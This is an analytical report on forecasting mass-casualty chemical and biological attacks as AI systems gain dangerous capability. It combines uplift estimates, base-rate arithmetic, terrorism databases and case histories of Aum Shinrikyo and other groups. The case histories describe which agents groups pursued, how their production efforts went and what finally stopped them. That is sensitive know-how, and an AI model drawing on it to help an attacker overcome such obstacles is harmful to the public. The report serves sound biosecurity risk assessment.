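# Estimating how often dangerous AI capability meets people who want mass casualties

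## Why a dangerous capability is not yet a catastrophe

A mass-casualty weapon is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon meant to kill or injure many people at once. States have built such weapons, and non-state groups and individuals have occasionally tried to. Since 2025, companies that make the most advanced AI systems have warned that their products may help people with little training make some of these weapons, mainly biological and chemical ones.

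A warning of this kind concerns a capability date, the date on which an AI system first gives a stated level of dangerous help. It is not a forecast of deaths. The date by which somebody has probably used that help to kill many people could follow within a year or two, after decades, or never if nobody tries or the safeguards hold.

Two capability dates come from company announcements. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, a precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) treats as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones.

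Companies can announce when their systems reach a dangerous capability because they can test for it. The date when harm becomes likely has to be estimated, because it depends on people the testers don't know and can't be found by testing a system.

### What a capability date records

Dates for when AI reached a dangerous capability are less certain than they sound. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High", which it defined as able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. Its earlier models were already close to that threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it even if no single improvement looked important.

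Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5.5. It found the model broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds, so it treated the new model the same way. It had reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In its summary for another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons. A forecaster who writes down "July 2025" or "September 2026" is therefore recording when a company decided to act as if its system could give this help, which may be earlier than when the system actually could.

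The capability date for novel weapons also depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold once covered AI that can "significantly help" people who want to do harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which is a much stricter standard. The same system could meet the old wording but not the new one. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of the present wording because it struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

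Anthropic runs these evaluations without the extra safeguards it puts in its products, such as automatic filters meant to detect and block requests for this kind of help. The results describe what the underlying model could do for someone who got past those filters, and an ordinary user should get less help than that.

Even if everyone agreed on when a system had crossed the line, the size of the danger would still be uncertain. Fortune, paraphrasing OpenAI's own framework for such ratings, reported that "High" could mean that biological or chemical terror attacks become more likely and more frequent, but that description doesn't include how much more. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic is if a study finds that an AI system enables a further 10% of science and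 engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus. For attacks by lone actors, his model puts the chance of such an epidemic at about 1% a year, up from about 0.15%, even if hypothetical future systems give strong help and nobody adds safeguards.

### The terms of the estimate

Capability is what a person or group could do if they tried, with the tools and help available to them. Companies also speak of a model's capabilities, but here the term covers the person and the model together. A weak chemist with a good AI assistant may be more capable than a better chemist working alone.

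The part of that capability which comes from AI is called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system instead of existing resources such as the internet. If 5 novices in 100 would succeed at some task with a search engine, and 15 in 100 with an AI system, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A correct answer from an AI system adds nothing if the user would have found it in a textbook, so a system can score highly on tests and still provide little uplift. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices, some with an AI system and some with only the internet. Between 5 and 7% of each group finished the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. The trial illustrates uplift well, but its AI systems dated from mid-2025, so it is a poor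 guide to what the models of late 2026 would do.

Intent is the wish to kill many people, strong enough to lead to sustained effort. Requiring sustained effort excludes the many people who only say violent things and the few who mean them briefly. The seven outside experts whom OpenAI invited to examine ChatGPT agent also found that persistence matters. They thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skill and judgement, and that the model made mistakes which could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. According to OpenAI's account of their findings, the real threat arises when a resourceful novice is willing to persist.

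An attempt is sustained practical work towards a mass-casualty weapon, which excludes threats, hoaxes and questions typed into a chatbot. Righetti sets the threshold at roughly one month of effort. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it needs to stay the same throughout, because a count that included every hoax would be far larger than a count of serious projects. A man who wants to kill as many people as possible and chooses a gun has the intent but would not appear in a list of attempts at CBRN weapons.

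To get from cases to a frequency, forecasters use a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a defined population over a defined time, such as three attempts in thirty years among a million people. The past cases treated as comparable to the event being forecast are called the reference class, and reasonable people choose it differently. For a forecast about lone actors (one person, or a handful, acting without direction from an organisation or a state), they might disagree about whether to include a sect with a large budget and its own laboratories. Including the sect adds to a thin record, but it also mixes in people with resources that a lone actor does not have.

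The attempt rate, which Righetti calls the "radicalization rate", is the number of attempts per million capable people per year. Its denominator is in person-years, so a million people observed for one year count the same as a hundred thousand observed for ten.

### The basic product

With these terms the estimate is a multiplication:

yearly risk = capable people × attempts per capable person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

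Strictly, the right-hand side is the expected number of successful attacks in a year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the yearly risk, which is the chance of at least one successful attack. At 0.01 expected attacks a year the two are practically identical, and at 0.1 the risk is about 9.5%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people in the world could build and use some weapon. Suppose also that there is one attempt a year for every million such people, and that one attempt in ten succeeds, while the others end in arrest, loss of nerve or a weapon that fails. There would then be an average of one attempt every ten years and one successful attack a century, a yearly risk of 1%.

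Now suppose an AI system raises the number of capable people from 100,000 to a million. If nothing else changes, there is one attempt a year and a successful attack about once in ten years, so the risk rises tenfold, in proportion to the number of capable people. This relies on the strong assumption that the 900,000 newcomers are as likely to want mass death as the original 100,000, and as good at causing it. The table shows what happens when they differ.

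| Assumption about the 900,000 newcomers | Attempts per year, whole population | Successful attacks per year | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomers (the starting point) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1× |
| Same attempt rate, same chance of success | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10× |
| One-tenth the attempt rate, same chance of success | 0.19 | 0.019 | 1.9× |
| One-tenth the attempt rate, half the chance of success | 0.19 | 0.0145 | 1.45× |
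| Three times the attempt rate, same chance of success | 2.8 | 0.28 | 28× |

The same jump in capability produces an increase of anywhere from less than 50% to 28-fold. None of the rows is far-fetched. Newcomers might make attempts less often because many who could build the weapon with an AI system's help would never think of doing so. They might make attempts more often if years of scientific training tend to weed out violent or unstable people, because an AI system would let newcomers skip that training.

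The first term of the product excludes people who try to build a weapon but lack the skill to succeed. If an AI system makes such people capable, they already intend to attack, so an average attempt rate taken from trained scientists would badly understate how often they will try. AI can also raise the last term by itself. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and thought a disgruntled virologist with AI help was more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same help. The first term already counts that virologist, so the AI help raises the risk without adding to the number of capable people.

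### The dispute over the attempt rate

Much of the disagreement about AI and mass-casualty weapons is about how many people want to cause mass death. On one view, judging the risk by when AI becomes capable overstates it, because very few people do. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it, and answered that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made the related point that having the skill doesn't make someone want to use it. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

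The opposite view is that capability dates understate the risk, because the difficulty of killing on a large scale has hidden people who wanted mass casualties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes, that there may be a large number of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The older literature gives this some support. Righetti writes that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, seldom attempted. If so, the small number of past attempts reflects both how hard such attacks are and how many people want to carry them out.

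At 10,000 biology PhDs a year, the United States produces 250,000 in 25 years. If one in a thousand of them attempted a mass-casualty attack each year, there would be 250 attempts a year. Nothing like that has happened, so the rate among trained biologists must be very low. At one attempt per million people per year, the whole group would make one attempt every four years; at one per ten million, it would make one every forty. A few decades of records cannot reliably distinguish these two rates, especially since some attempts may never have come to light. Among ten million capable people, however, the higher rate would mean ten attempts a year and the lower rate one.

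A rate for trained biologists also doesn't establish what other people would do with the same ability. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, and told Transformer that with so few, it is hard to say whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Past cases are still somewhat informative, because the people involved left evidence of what they wanted, how long they kept trying and where they failed.

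The report therefore starts by counting past attempts under one definition. It then covers the people behind them, first organised groups and then lone actors, including what they wanted and what stopped them. Dividing the count by person-years gives an attempt rate, which will have wide margins because there are few cases. The next step adjusts for AI uplift in the number of capable people and their chance of success, and then for the possibility that easier means lead to more attempts. Recorded requests to chatbots offer a partial check on intent. The last step converts the yearly risk into a date.

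## Counting past attempts

Researchers who count past attempts at mass-casualty weapons mostly draw on four lists. One has 14 terrorist cases involving biological weapons and another has about 130. Much of that gap comes from what the compilers chose to include.

### The four lists

The largest database is the violent non-state actor CBRN event database, maintained by the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events in it across 65 countries from 1990 to 2024. In 284 of them, someone attacked with a CBRN agent or tried to. In the other 309, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them first. About 77% of the events involved chemicals and 22% involved biological agents. Roughly half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons that living things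 produce and do not spread from person to person. START uses only public sources and excludes crimes without an ideological motive.

Righetti searched a 2024 version of this database and reports 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, 263 of them successful. For biological agents he reports 130 attempts and 26 successes. These figures are close to Binder's, whose percentages imply about 132 biological events and who counts 28 biological attacks. The small differences are probably because START was still adding cases. Its *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* dates the latest version to 31 December 2024.

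The word "successful" is more doubtful. The "Success %" column in Binder's table of events by ideology shows attacks, including attempted ones, as a share of all events. Righetti's 263 is so close to Binder's 284 that it probably also counts cases in which someone used an agent or tried to. If so, 263 out of 581, or 45%, is not the chance that a person who wants a CBRN weapon gets one, because it leaves out a plotter whom the police arrested with a finished weapon and includes one whose weapon failed.

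Much of the older literature cites POICN (Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors), START's earlier collection of ideologically motivated cases. It had 517 events from 1990 to 2017 when *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it to other researchers. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents use CBRN weapons, gives 224 actual uses among the 517. As of 2017, 107 of POICN's incidents were bioterrorist. START's present database grew out of POICN, so those 107 incidents and the 130 in the present database are largely the same cases. The two counts therefore can't be added together, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

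Seth Carus compiled case histories of terrorists and criminals who turned to biological agents. According to Righetti, they include 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists who were interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired an agent. START, by comparison, counted 130 cases in thirty-five years. Some of the gap may be real, because CBRN events became much more frequent in the early 1990s, but Carus and START are very unlikely to have used the same criteria.

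The Global Terrorism Database, also a START project, covers terrorism of every kind. Its compilers rely on open media sources and add information only after judging the sources credible, according to UM Ventures, the university's technology-transfer arm. It lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2019, 38 of them as biological. It includes attempted attacks but not plots, and that omission matters for weapons that people pursue more often than they use. *Breaking taboos* cites estimates of 40 cases in which non-state actors pursued radiological material and more than 60 serious attacks or plots against nuclear facilities, many of which a list of attacks alone would miss.

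### From 581 events to ten

Anyone compiling a dataset of past attempts has to decide whether to count hoaxes. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* describes its contents as attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots". It has no category for hoaxes, so most of them should already be excluded.

Proto-plots are harder to count because it is unclear when interest in a weapon becomes work on one. Binder describes what interest insurgent groups have shown in biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as purely exploratory, which falls well short of an attempt. The published totals offer only one clear way to narrow the count, which is to keep the cases where someone used an agent or tried to. This reduces Righetti's 581 cases to 263. It wrongly excludes a person who spent a year in a makeshift laboratory before the police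 arrived, and wrongly includes one who stole an industrial chemical and released it the same afternoon, so the number of real attempts could be higher or lower than 263.

The next decision is whether to count attempts to poison one person or only attempts to kill many. Binder does not break the events down by how many people the attackers hoped to kill, but his categories show that the total includes different kinds of attack. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place in or around an active insurgency, where fighters often use chemicals as a battlefield weapon, and Binder complains that researchers have confused this with terrorism for decades. Excluding these leaves at most 162. Anti-abortion activists carried out another 22, and it would be odd to treat those as failed attempts at mass murder.

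The last choice is between counting groups and counting individuals. Formal groups account for 64% of START's events, individuals for 14%, and small autonomous cells of two to nine people for 8%, with the rest unknown. People who acted entirely alone account for about 84 events. Including cells, which is closer to the meaning of "lone actor" here, raises the count to about 130.

The table applies these choices to Righetti's figures. Those don't include the number of intended victims, so the third row narrows the count by type of weapon instead.

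| Cases kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| All recorded events, with most hoaxes already out | 581 |
| Someone used an agent or tried to | 263 |
| The agent was biological | 26 |
| One individual was responsible | 10 |

Filtering cases by weapon is a poor way to filter by intent, because many of the biological cases involve toxins, which people often use against a single victim. Some or all of the remaining ten may not have wanted mass casualties.

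Judging intent more closely requires reading the cases one by one. For each case, Righetti asks whether the person would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. Among people with science or engineering degrees, he counts about two such cases in thirty years, drawing partly on a separate list by the researcher Rose Hadshar. This count depends on his judgement of what people would have done in circumstances they never faced, and another careful reader might count none or five.

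### The criminals whom the count leaves out

START's rule on motive excludes more than petty poisonings. START also keeps a database of 541 identified people who used or pursued CBRN weapons, which, unlike its event database, includes criminals. Of the 184 who acted as individuals, 136, or about three-quarters, had criminal motives. A forecaster who follows the event database's rule therefore excludes all 136, including the deadliest. Binder reports that 12 individuals each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and that all 12 had criminal motives.

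In 2024 START began a separate database of criminal events. It has 71 so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and individuals were responsible for 87% of them. The events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Binder notes that many of these offenders released an agent among the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, and that such attacks are much more likely to injure large numbers of people than attacks on a chosen victim. He also found that offenders did not always intend to cause so many casualties, and that some did not know what would happen or did not care.

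Ideology seems the wrong filter for a forecast about lone actors. A man who wants to kill a crowd because he hates his employer has the relevant intent, whether or not he has a political programme. It would make more sense to filter by target instead, keeping everyone who targeted the public and dropping everyone who targeted one person, but nobody has yet published START's combined data filtered that way.

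### How rarely attacks kill

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Using the Global Terrorism Database, Righetti reports that about 25% of attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States caused any deaths. Attacks that kill many people are a subset of these, so they make up at most about 11% of attacks in the United States, and in practice far less.

Righetti assumes that most attackers were trying to kill, in which case these figures are evidence of poor planning. *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that uses the same database for 2010 to 2019, suggests that terrorism may not be mainly about causing deaths. It points out that groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA had political goals they could not have achieved if everyone had died. Each reading is probably right about some attackers. A forecaster could mistakenly count the same low figure twice, first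 as evidence that few people want mass death and again as evidence that those who do are incompetent.

CBRN attacks are not obviously deadlier. Binder counts 65 of the 284 that killed at least one person through the agent itself, which is 23%. (He prints 31.3%, a figure that his own counts do not support.) The known deaths come to 546 over 35 years, and that total limits how many large attacks there can have been. Suppose that *k* of the 65 fatal attacks killed 100 people or more, and that each of the others killed only one. Then

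100*k* + (65 − *k*) ≤ 546

which gives *k* ≤ 4. At most four of the 284 attacks, or 1.4%, can have killed a hundred people on the known figures, and the true number may well be zero. The limit is not airtight, because for 28 of the attacks the public record is too thin to establish how many people died.

Biological attacks are a small part of even this record. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempted attack in the database has used a toxin. The count therefore contains very little direct evidence about a deliberate epidemic, the event that worries people most.

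### Plots that never reach the record

START uses no restricted government material and interviews no investigators, so a plot that the authorities keep quiet about cannot enter its databases. According to an FBI assessment quoted by Righetti, American state and local authorities are not required to report crimes that appear ideologically motivated when they handle the cases themselves. Police and prosecutors may also prefer not to publicise a case, or may charge the offender with something less alarming.

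Plots that people abandon are even harder to find. Of START's 309 events that never became attacks, the plotters are known to have abandoned only 32. People probably give up on something so difficult more often than that. Plots seem to become public mostly because somebody intervenes, and a person who quietly loses interest leaves no arrest or trial behind. In 12 of the 32 cases, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have first looked into CBRN weapons and dropped the idea, though nobody has demonstrated this.

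The record also depends on how open each country's courts are. About 35% of the people in START's actor database operated in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Binder considers it more likely that the American justice system is unusually transparent than that Americans are unusually prone to such attempts. The United States accounts for 125 of the 593 events, so if other countries had as many recorded events per person, the world total would be about 3,000. That estimate is too high if Americans do make more attempts per person, but it gives some idea of how many events could be missing.

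The database is least complete for recent years, because news of a case can take years to emerge. START's researchers went back as far as January 2000 to add events they had missed. The number of events per year has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. The decline has lasted long enough that it is probably real, but the counts for the last few years will rise as late cases are added.

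The gap between public cases and experts' private beliefs is most striking for ricin, a toxin. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was above ten a year, more than thirty times as high.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of public list. Righetti took his eight incidents from Wikipedia. START's criminal database has 29 biological events, of which 69%, or 20, involved ricin. Those 20 cases were spread worldwide, and most fell within about a decade. If the American share was 62%, as it was for the whole database, about 12 of them were in the United States, or a little over one a year. Public sources alone therefore support a figure perhaps four times Righetti's. The rest of the gap depends on statements by experts, who may have seen confidential cases but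 may also have been counting everyone who intended an attack, whether or not they did any work towards one.

A thirtyfold undercount for ricin does not carry over to mass-casualty weapons. Many ricin cases are small enough for local police to deal with without anyone else hearing of them. A serious attempt to kill thousands takes longer and probably involves more purchases and mistakes that other people might notice. If the attack succeeded, the deaths would be hard to miss, although investigators might not recognise them as deliberate. The undercount is therefore likely to be small for successful large attacks and larger for failed ones. Nobody has a good way to measure it for attempts abandoned after a month or two.

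### Doubtful cases and visible successes

Some of the recorded cases arguably don't belong in the data. Binder concedes that START included certain events because they were prominent and might have had an ideological element, though they would fit better elsewhere. The 593 include 43 events that START classes as criminal and 60 whose ideology is unknown. Press reports can also make a proto-plot look more serious than it was, because officials announcing an arrest have little reason to say how far the suspect was from a working weapon.

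A single source can also distort the total. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by one group, and it reported only two other events from 1990 to 2024. Nearly all 22 count as attacks, so about one in thirteen attacks in the database depends on one government's account of one group. Even when every event is genuine, the attacks in a campaign are not independent decisions. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo produced the database's first surge of attacks, in the early 1990s, but a forecaster estimating how often people decide to pursue such weapons should count the sect once.

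Successes are easier to observe than failures, as Righetti points out, so the share of recorded attempts that succeed is likely to be too high. This bias has less effect on the estimate of historical risk, which is the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of success. Righetti's search found 48 biological events by individuals, ten of them "successful" and 38 not. Suppose that all the successes came to light but only one failure in five did. There would then have been 190 failures and 200 attempts in all, and the success rate would be 5% instead of 21%. Multiplying the larger number of attempts by the lower success rate still gives ten successes.

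The errors no longer cancel when something changes the odds for people who would otherwise have failed. If a new tool turned one failure in ten into a success, the 38 recorded failures would yield about four more successes, while the 190 real failures, including hidden ones, would yield 19. If there were no hidden failures and half of the recorded ones were idle talk that the press had inflated, the tool would add only about two.

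## Organized groups that sought mass casualties

The number of past failures that a new tool would have turned into successes depends on why they failed, and most case records are too thin to establish the reason. Organised groups leave more evidence, because members testify and the police find buildings, equipment and accounts. For each group, a forecaster needs to know whether it wanted mass death, how much money and skill it had, and what stopped it. A group's binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would most likely have changed the outcome. A group without a competent biologist and a group that never wanted to kill anyone may both have killed nobody, but easier access to expertise makes only the first more dangerous.

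Researchers know most about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, drew on interviews and letters from former senior members, several of them on death row. The head of the sect's biological programme would not talk to the researchers. In the first edition they believed that Aum's factory had produced a little sarin, but by the second, after more interviews, they believed it had produced none. Accounts of less-studied groups deserve a good deal of caution, since even researchers with this much access got such a point wrong.

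### How Aum came to want mass death

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara. His early sermons upheld the Buddhist rule against killing. By 1986 he was teaching that the world was heading for catastrophe and that his followers could prevent it if at least 30,000 people gave up ordinary life to join him. At the end of 1989 only 390 had. By then Aum had lowered its aim from saving the world to saving its own members.

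Aum's violence started with the cover-up of a follower's drowning during training in September 1988. The leaders secretly burned the body because the death would have harmed the group's application for legal status as a religion. Five months later they strangled a witness who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, together with his wife and baby son. Asahara told the killers that the family would be reborn in a higher world.

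Asahara had decided to hasten the apocalypse, but first he sought power through an election. He reasoned that if Aum could not win control of the country by votes, the defeat would be a sign from God to go ahead with destruction. In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament and spent about $7 million. None won, and Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. Within months his followers were driving around Tokyo spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin.

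Asahara apparently expected the attack to work, which counts as intent under the definition used here. While the trucks were being prepared, he told followers that everyone outside Aum was doomed and summoned them to a seminar on a distant island where they would be safe. About 1,000 people came.

Aum's intent to cause mass casualties was erratic. Danzig and colleagues found no strategy behind its choice of weapons, and compare Asahara and his scientists to children who tired of one toy and picked up the next. The sect also looked into lasers, plasma weapons and uranium mining. When the researchers asked why the military work resumed in 1992 after a break of more than a year, Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, replied that everything depended on Asahara's mood. Some later attacks were attempts to murder particular enemies. An analyst reading Aum's doctrine could have learned that the sect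 expected the end of the world, but not what year it would try to bring that about.

### Biological weapons that harmed nobody

Few non-state groups have had resources comparable to Aum's. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and cites a US Senate estimate that its total resources exceeded $1 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that most officials and experts put worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000. Far fewer people knowingly worked on weapons. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members who helped in the workshops often did not know what they were making.

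Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had left a graduate course in virology to join the sect, but the weapons Asahara wanted required someone who could work with bacteria, a different skill. Endo began with botulinum toxin because one of Asahara's lieutenants had named it when Asahara asked for the most powerful poison. The leaders avoided legitimate suppliers because they feared the police could trace an order and because they thought the sect could do everything faster and more cheaply itself.

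From March to July 1990, Aum made between 20 and 40 releases at targets that included parliament, the imperial palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect noticed the releases. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The wrong strain, contamination, loss of potency and poor dispersal could each explain the failure, but Danzig and colleagues cannot say which did.

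In 1993 Endo tried anthrax, using a harmless strain meant for vaccinating animals. Former members told the researchers that everyone involved knew the strain was harmless but believed that Endo had made it dangerous. Genetic analysis of a surviving sample indicates that he had not. As before, the leaders ordered mass production without establishing that the product worked, and the home-made sprayers kept breaking down. Several members accidentally inhaled the material and did not get sick.

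Endo blamed the sprayers, while others blamed the bacteria. They could not ask an outsider to settle the matter, and Endo's high religious rank protected his programme. By August 1993 Asahara was losing interest. Bleek reports that Asahara came to suspect American officials of exaggerating the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

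Aum's chemical programme went much better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, produced a small amount of sarin by July 1993, within about a month of equipping his laboratory. Hideo Murai, the physics graduate who directed much of the weapons work, then asked for 70 tonnes. Aum built a factory, and about 100 members worked on it. The United Nations later valued the building and its contents at $30 million.

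Aum's factory never produced sarin. Nakagawa blamed poor management by Murai and his chief engineer, who tried to run a laboratory process at industrial scale without adapting it. All the sarin that Aum used came from laboratory production.

Its first two attacks, in November and December 1993, were attempts to kill the leader of a rival religious movement. Before the second, an engineer warned Murai that the truck would catch fire, but Murai overruled him. The truck did catch fire, and one of the men aboard was severely poisoned and survived only because his companions had antidotes.

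On 27 June 1994 Aum attacked a judges' residence in Matsumoto with gas because it expected the judges to rule against the sect in a lawsuit. The judges survived, but the wind carried the gas towards neighbouring homes. Danzig and colleagues give 8 dead and 200 injured, while Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives 7 dead and 600 injured. Aum was trying to assassinate the judges and did not care how many others died, so the attack is hard to classify in a count that has to mark each case as either targeted or indiscriminate.

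Aum improvised the Tokyo attack. After newspapers reported on 1 January 1995 that sarin residues had been found near its factory, the leaders expected a raid and ordered members to destroy the stock. In March they learned that the police were about to search the sect's buildings. On 18 March they planned the attack and had a new batch made from leftover ingredients, which members carried onto the subway on the morning of the 20th. The batch was about half as strong as the one used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues think Asahara wanted a disaster large enough to fulfil his prophecy and help him seize power.

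Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. Japan's Ministry of Justice puts the injured at more than 5,800. Danzig and colleagues give a total of 6,252, mainly people who sought compensation, and estimate that only a few hundred suffered serious physical injury. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, thinks a conventional bomb would probably have killed more.

Aum could also plausibly have killed many more people. Danzig and colleagues believe the attack would have been far deadlier if the sect had kept its purer stock or dispersed the weak batch better. Nakagawa told them that mass production was only a few years away. His opinion carries some weight because he was there, but he was judging a project that the people running it had already failed to complete.

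### Persistence, and a slow police force

The sect kept trying despite repeated failures and accidents that injured its own members. It moved from one biological agent to another, then to chemicals, and replaced the truck that burned with a better one. Danzig and colleagues see a group's early failures as a warning that it may succeed if it keeps trying.

Aum had time to keep trying because the police were slow to act. Officers found an Aum badge in the murdered lawyer's home but did not visit the sect until 16 days after the killings, and by then Asahara was in Germany with several of the killers. In 1993 neighbours complained about a stench from the building where Aum was releasing its supposed anthrax. The police took samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, detectives focused on one of the victims, who had weedkiller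 at home. Soil samples pointed to sarin production, but Japan had no law against making poison gas, and the police prepared their raid only after a fingerprint tied an Aum member to a kidnapping.

Still, this half-hearted policing held Aum back more than the dangers of the work did. When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in October 1990, the sect assumed a search would follow and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Fear of another search deprived it of the purer sarin in 1995. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. The longer a project takes, the more chances the police and informers have to interrupt it, even by accident.

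Raids began two days after the subway attack. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the police arrested Asahara on 16 May and 80 to 90% of members left. Aum injured four people in another chemical attack that May, and then its weapons programmes ended.

Even with all this evidence, the number of attacks depends on what counts as an attack. Nakagawa pointed out that the 1990 releases could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or, because the liquid contained no working toxin, as none.

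### Four other groups

In September 1984 the Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food in the town of The Dalles with a common cause of food poisoning. Zanders reports that 751 people fell ill, which made it a very successful biological attack by number of casualties. The group wanted to keep local people from voting in an election for county commissioners, two of whom opposed the commune's building plans. During planning, the guru reportedly said that it was best not to hurt people, but that nobody should worry if a few died. The group had the means to make more people ill, but it stopped in October once it saw that the plan would not change the election result.

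Two college students in Chicago founded R.I.S.E. in the early 1970s to kill most of humanity and start again with a small chosen group. They had access to a laboratory and planned to spread typhoid through the city's water, though ordinary water treatment would probably have prevented this. Recruits went to the authorities, and police arrested both founders in January 1972 before they could try. R.I.S.E. had only a handful of members, so a forecaster could reasonably count it among lone actors instead of organised groups.

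Al-Qaeda had money, and its attacks of September 2001 and its leaders' statements show that it intended to cause mass casualties. In a 1999 memo, later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the organisation had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian with a degree in biochemistry, and set up a laboratory near Kandahar to work on anthrax. Other members carried out crude chemical experiments on animals. The group lost its Afghan bases in the American invasion at the end of 2001, and the public record does not establish how close it had come to a usable biological weapon.

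The Islamic State controlled cities, tax revenue and university laboratories in Iraq and Syria from 2014, and some of its specialists had worked in Iraq's former weapons industry. It made crude mustard agent and used it and chlorine, mostly in battles for territory. These chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs. Air strikes killed or scattered its specialists, and it lost its facilities when it lost the cities.

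Lucey's master's thesis at Johns Hopkins University, *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (2021), compares the Islamic State's chemical programme with Aum's. Lucey concludes that a group is more likely to make a serious chemical effort if it has a safe haven or can change its technical approach, such as by switching from a complex agent to a simpler one. This fits the Islamic State, which settled for weapons within its reach. It also helps explain why the group's many attacks reveal little about its ability to make anything more advanced.

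| Group | Did it want mass death? | Money and skill | Outcome | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological programme | Yes, from 1990 | Very rich; a virologist and a doctor, but no experienced bacteriologist | At least 30 releases, no known human casualties | Harmless material and lack of hands-on skill |
| Aum, chemical programme | Yes, alongside assassinations | A $30 million factory and a capable chemist | 7 or 8 dead in Matsumoto, 13 in Tokyo | Large-scale production and dispersal, then fear of the police |
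| Rajneeshees | No | A wealthy commune with enough skill for its purpose | 751 ill, no deaths | Intent |
| R.I.S.E. | Yes | Two students with a few recruits and little money | Arrests before any attack | Informers, and probably skill |
| Al-Qaeda | Yes | Ample money, a few trained scientists and, until 2001, a safe haven | No mass-casualty CBRN attack | Loss of the haven; skill uncertain |
| Islamic State | Yes, though it used chemicals mainly in battle | Territory, revenue and experienced specialists | Many chemical attacks, comparatively few deaths | Crude agents, then loss of territory and staff |

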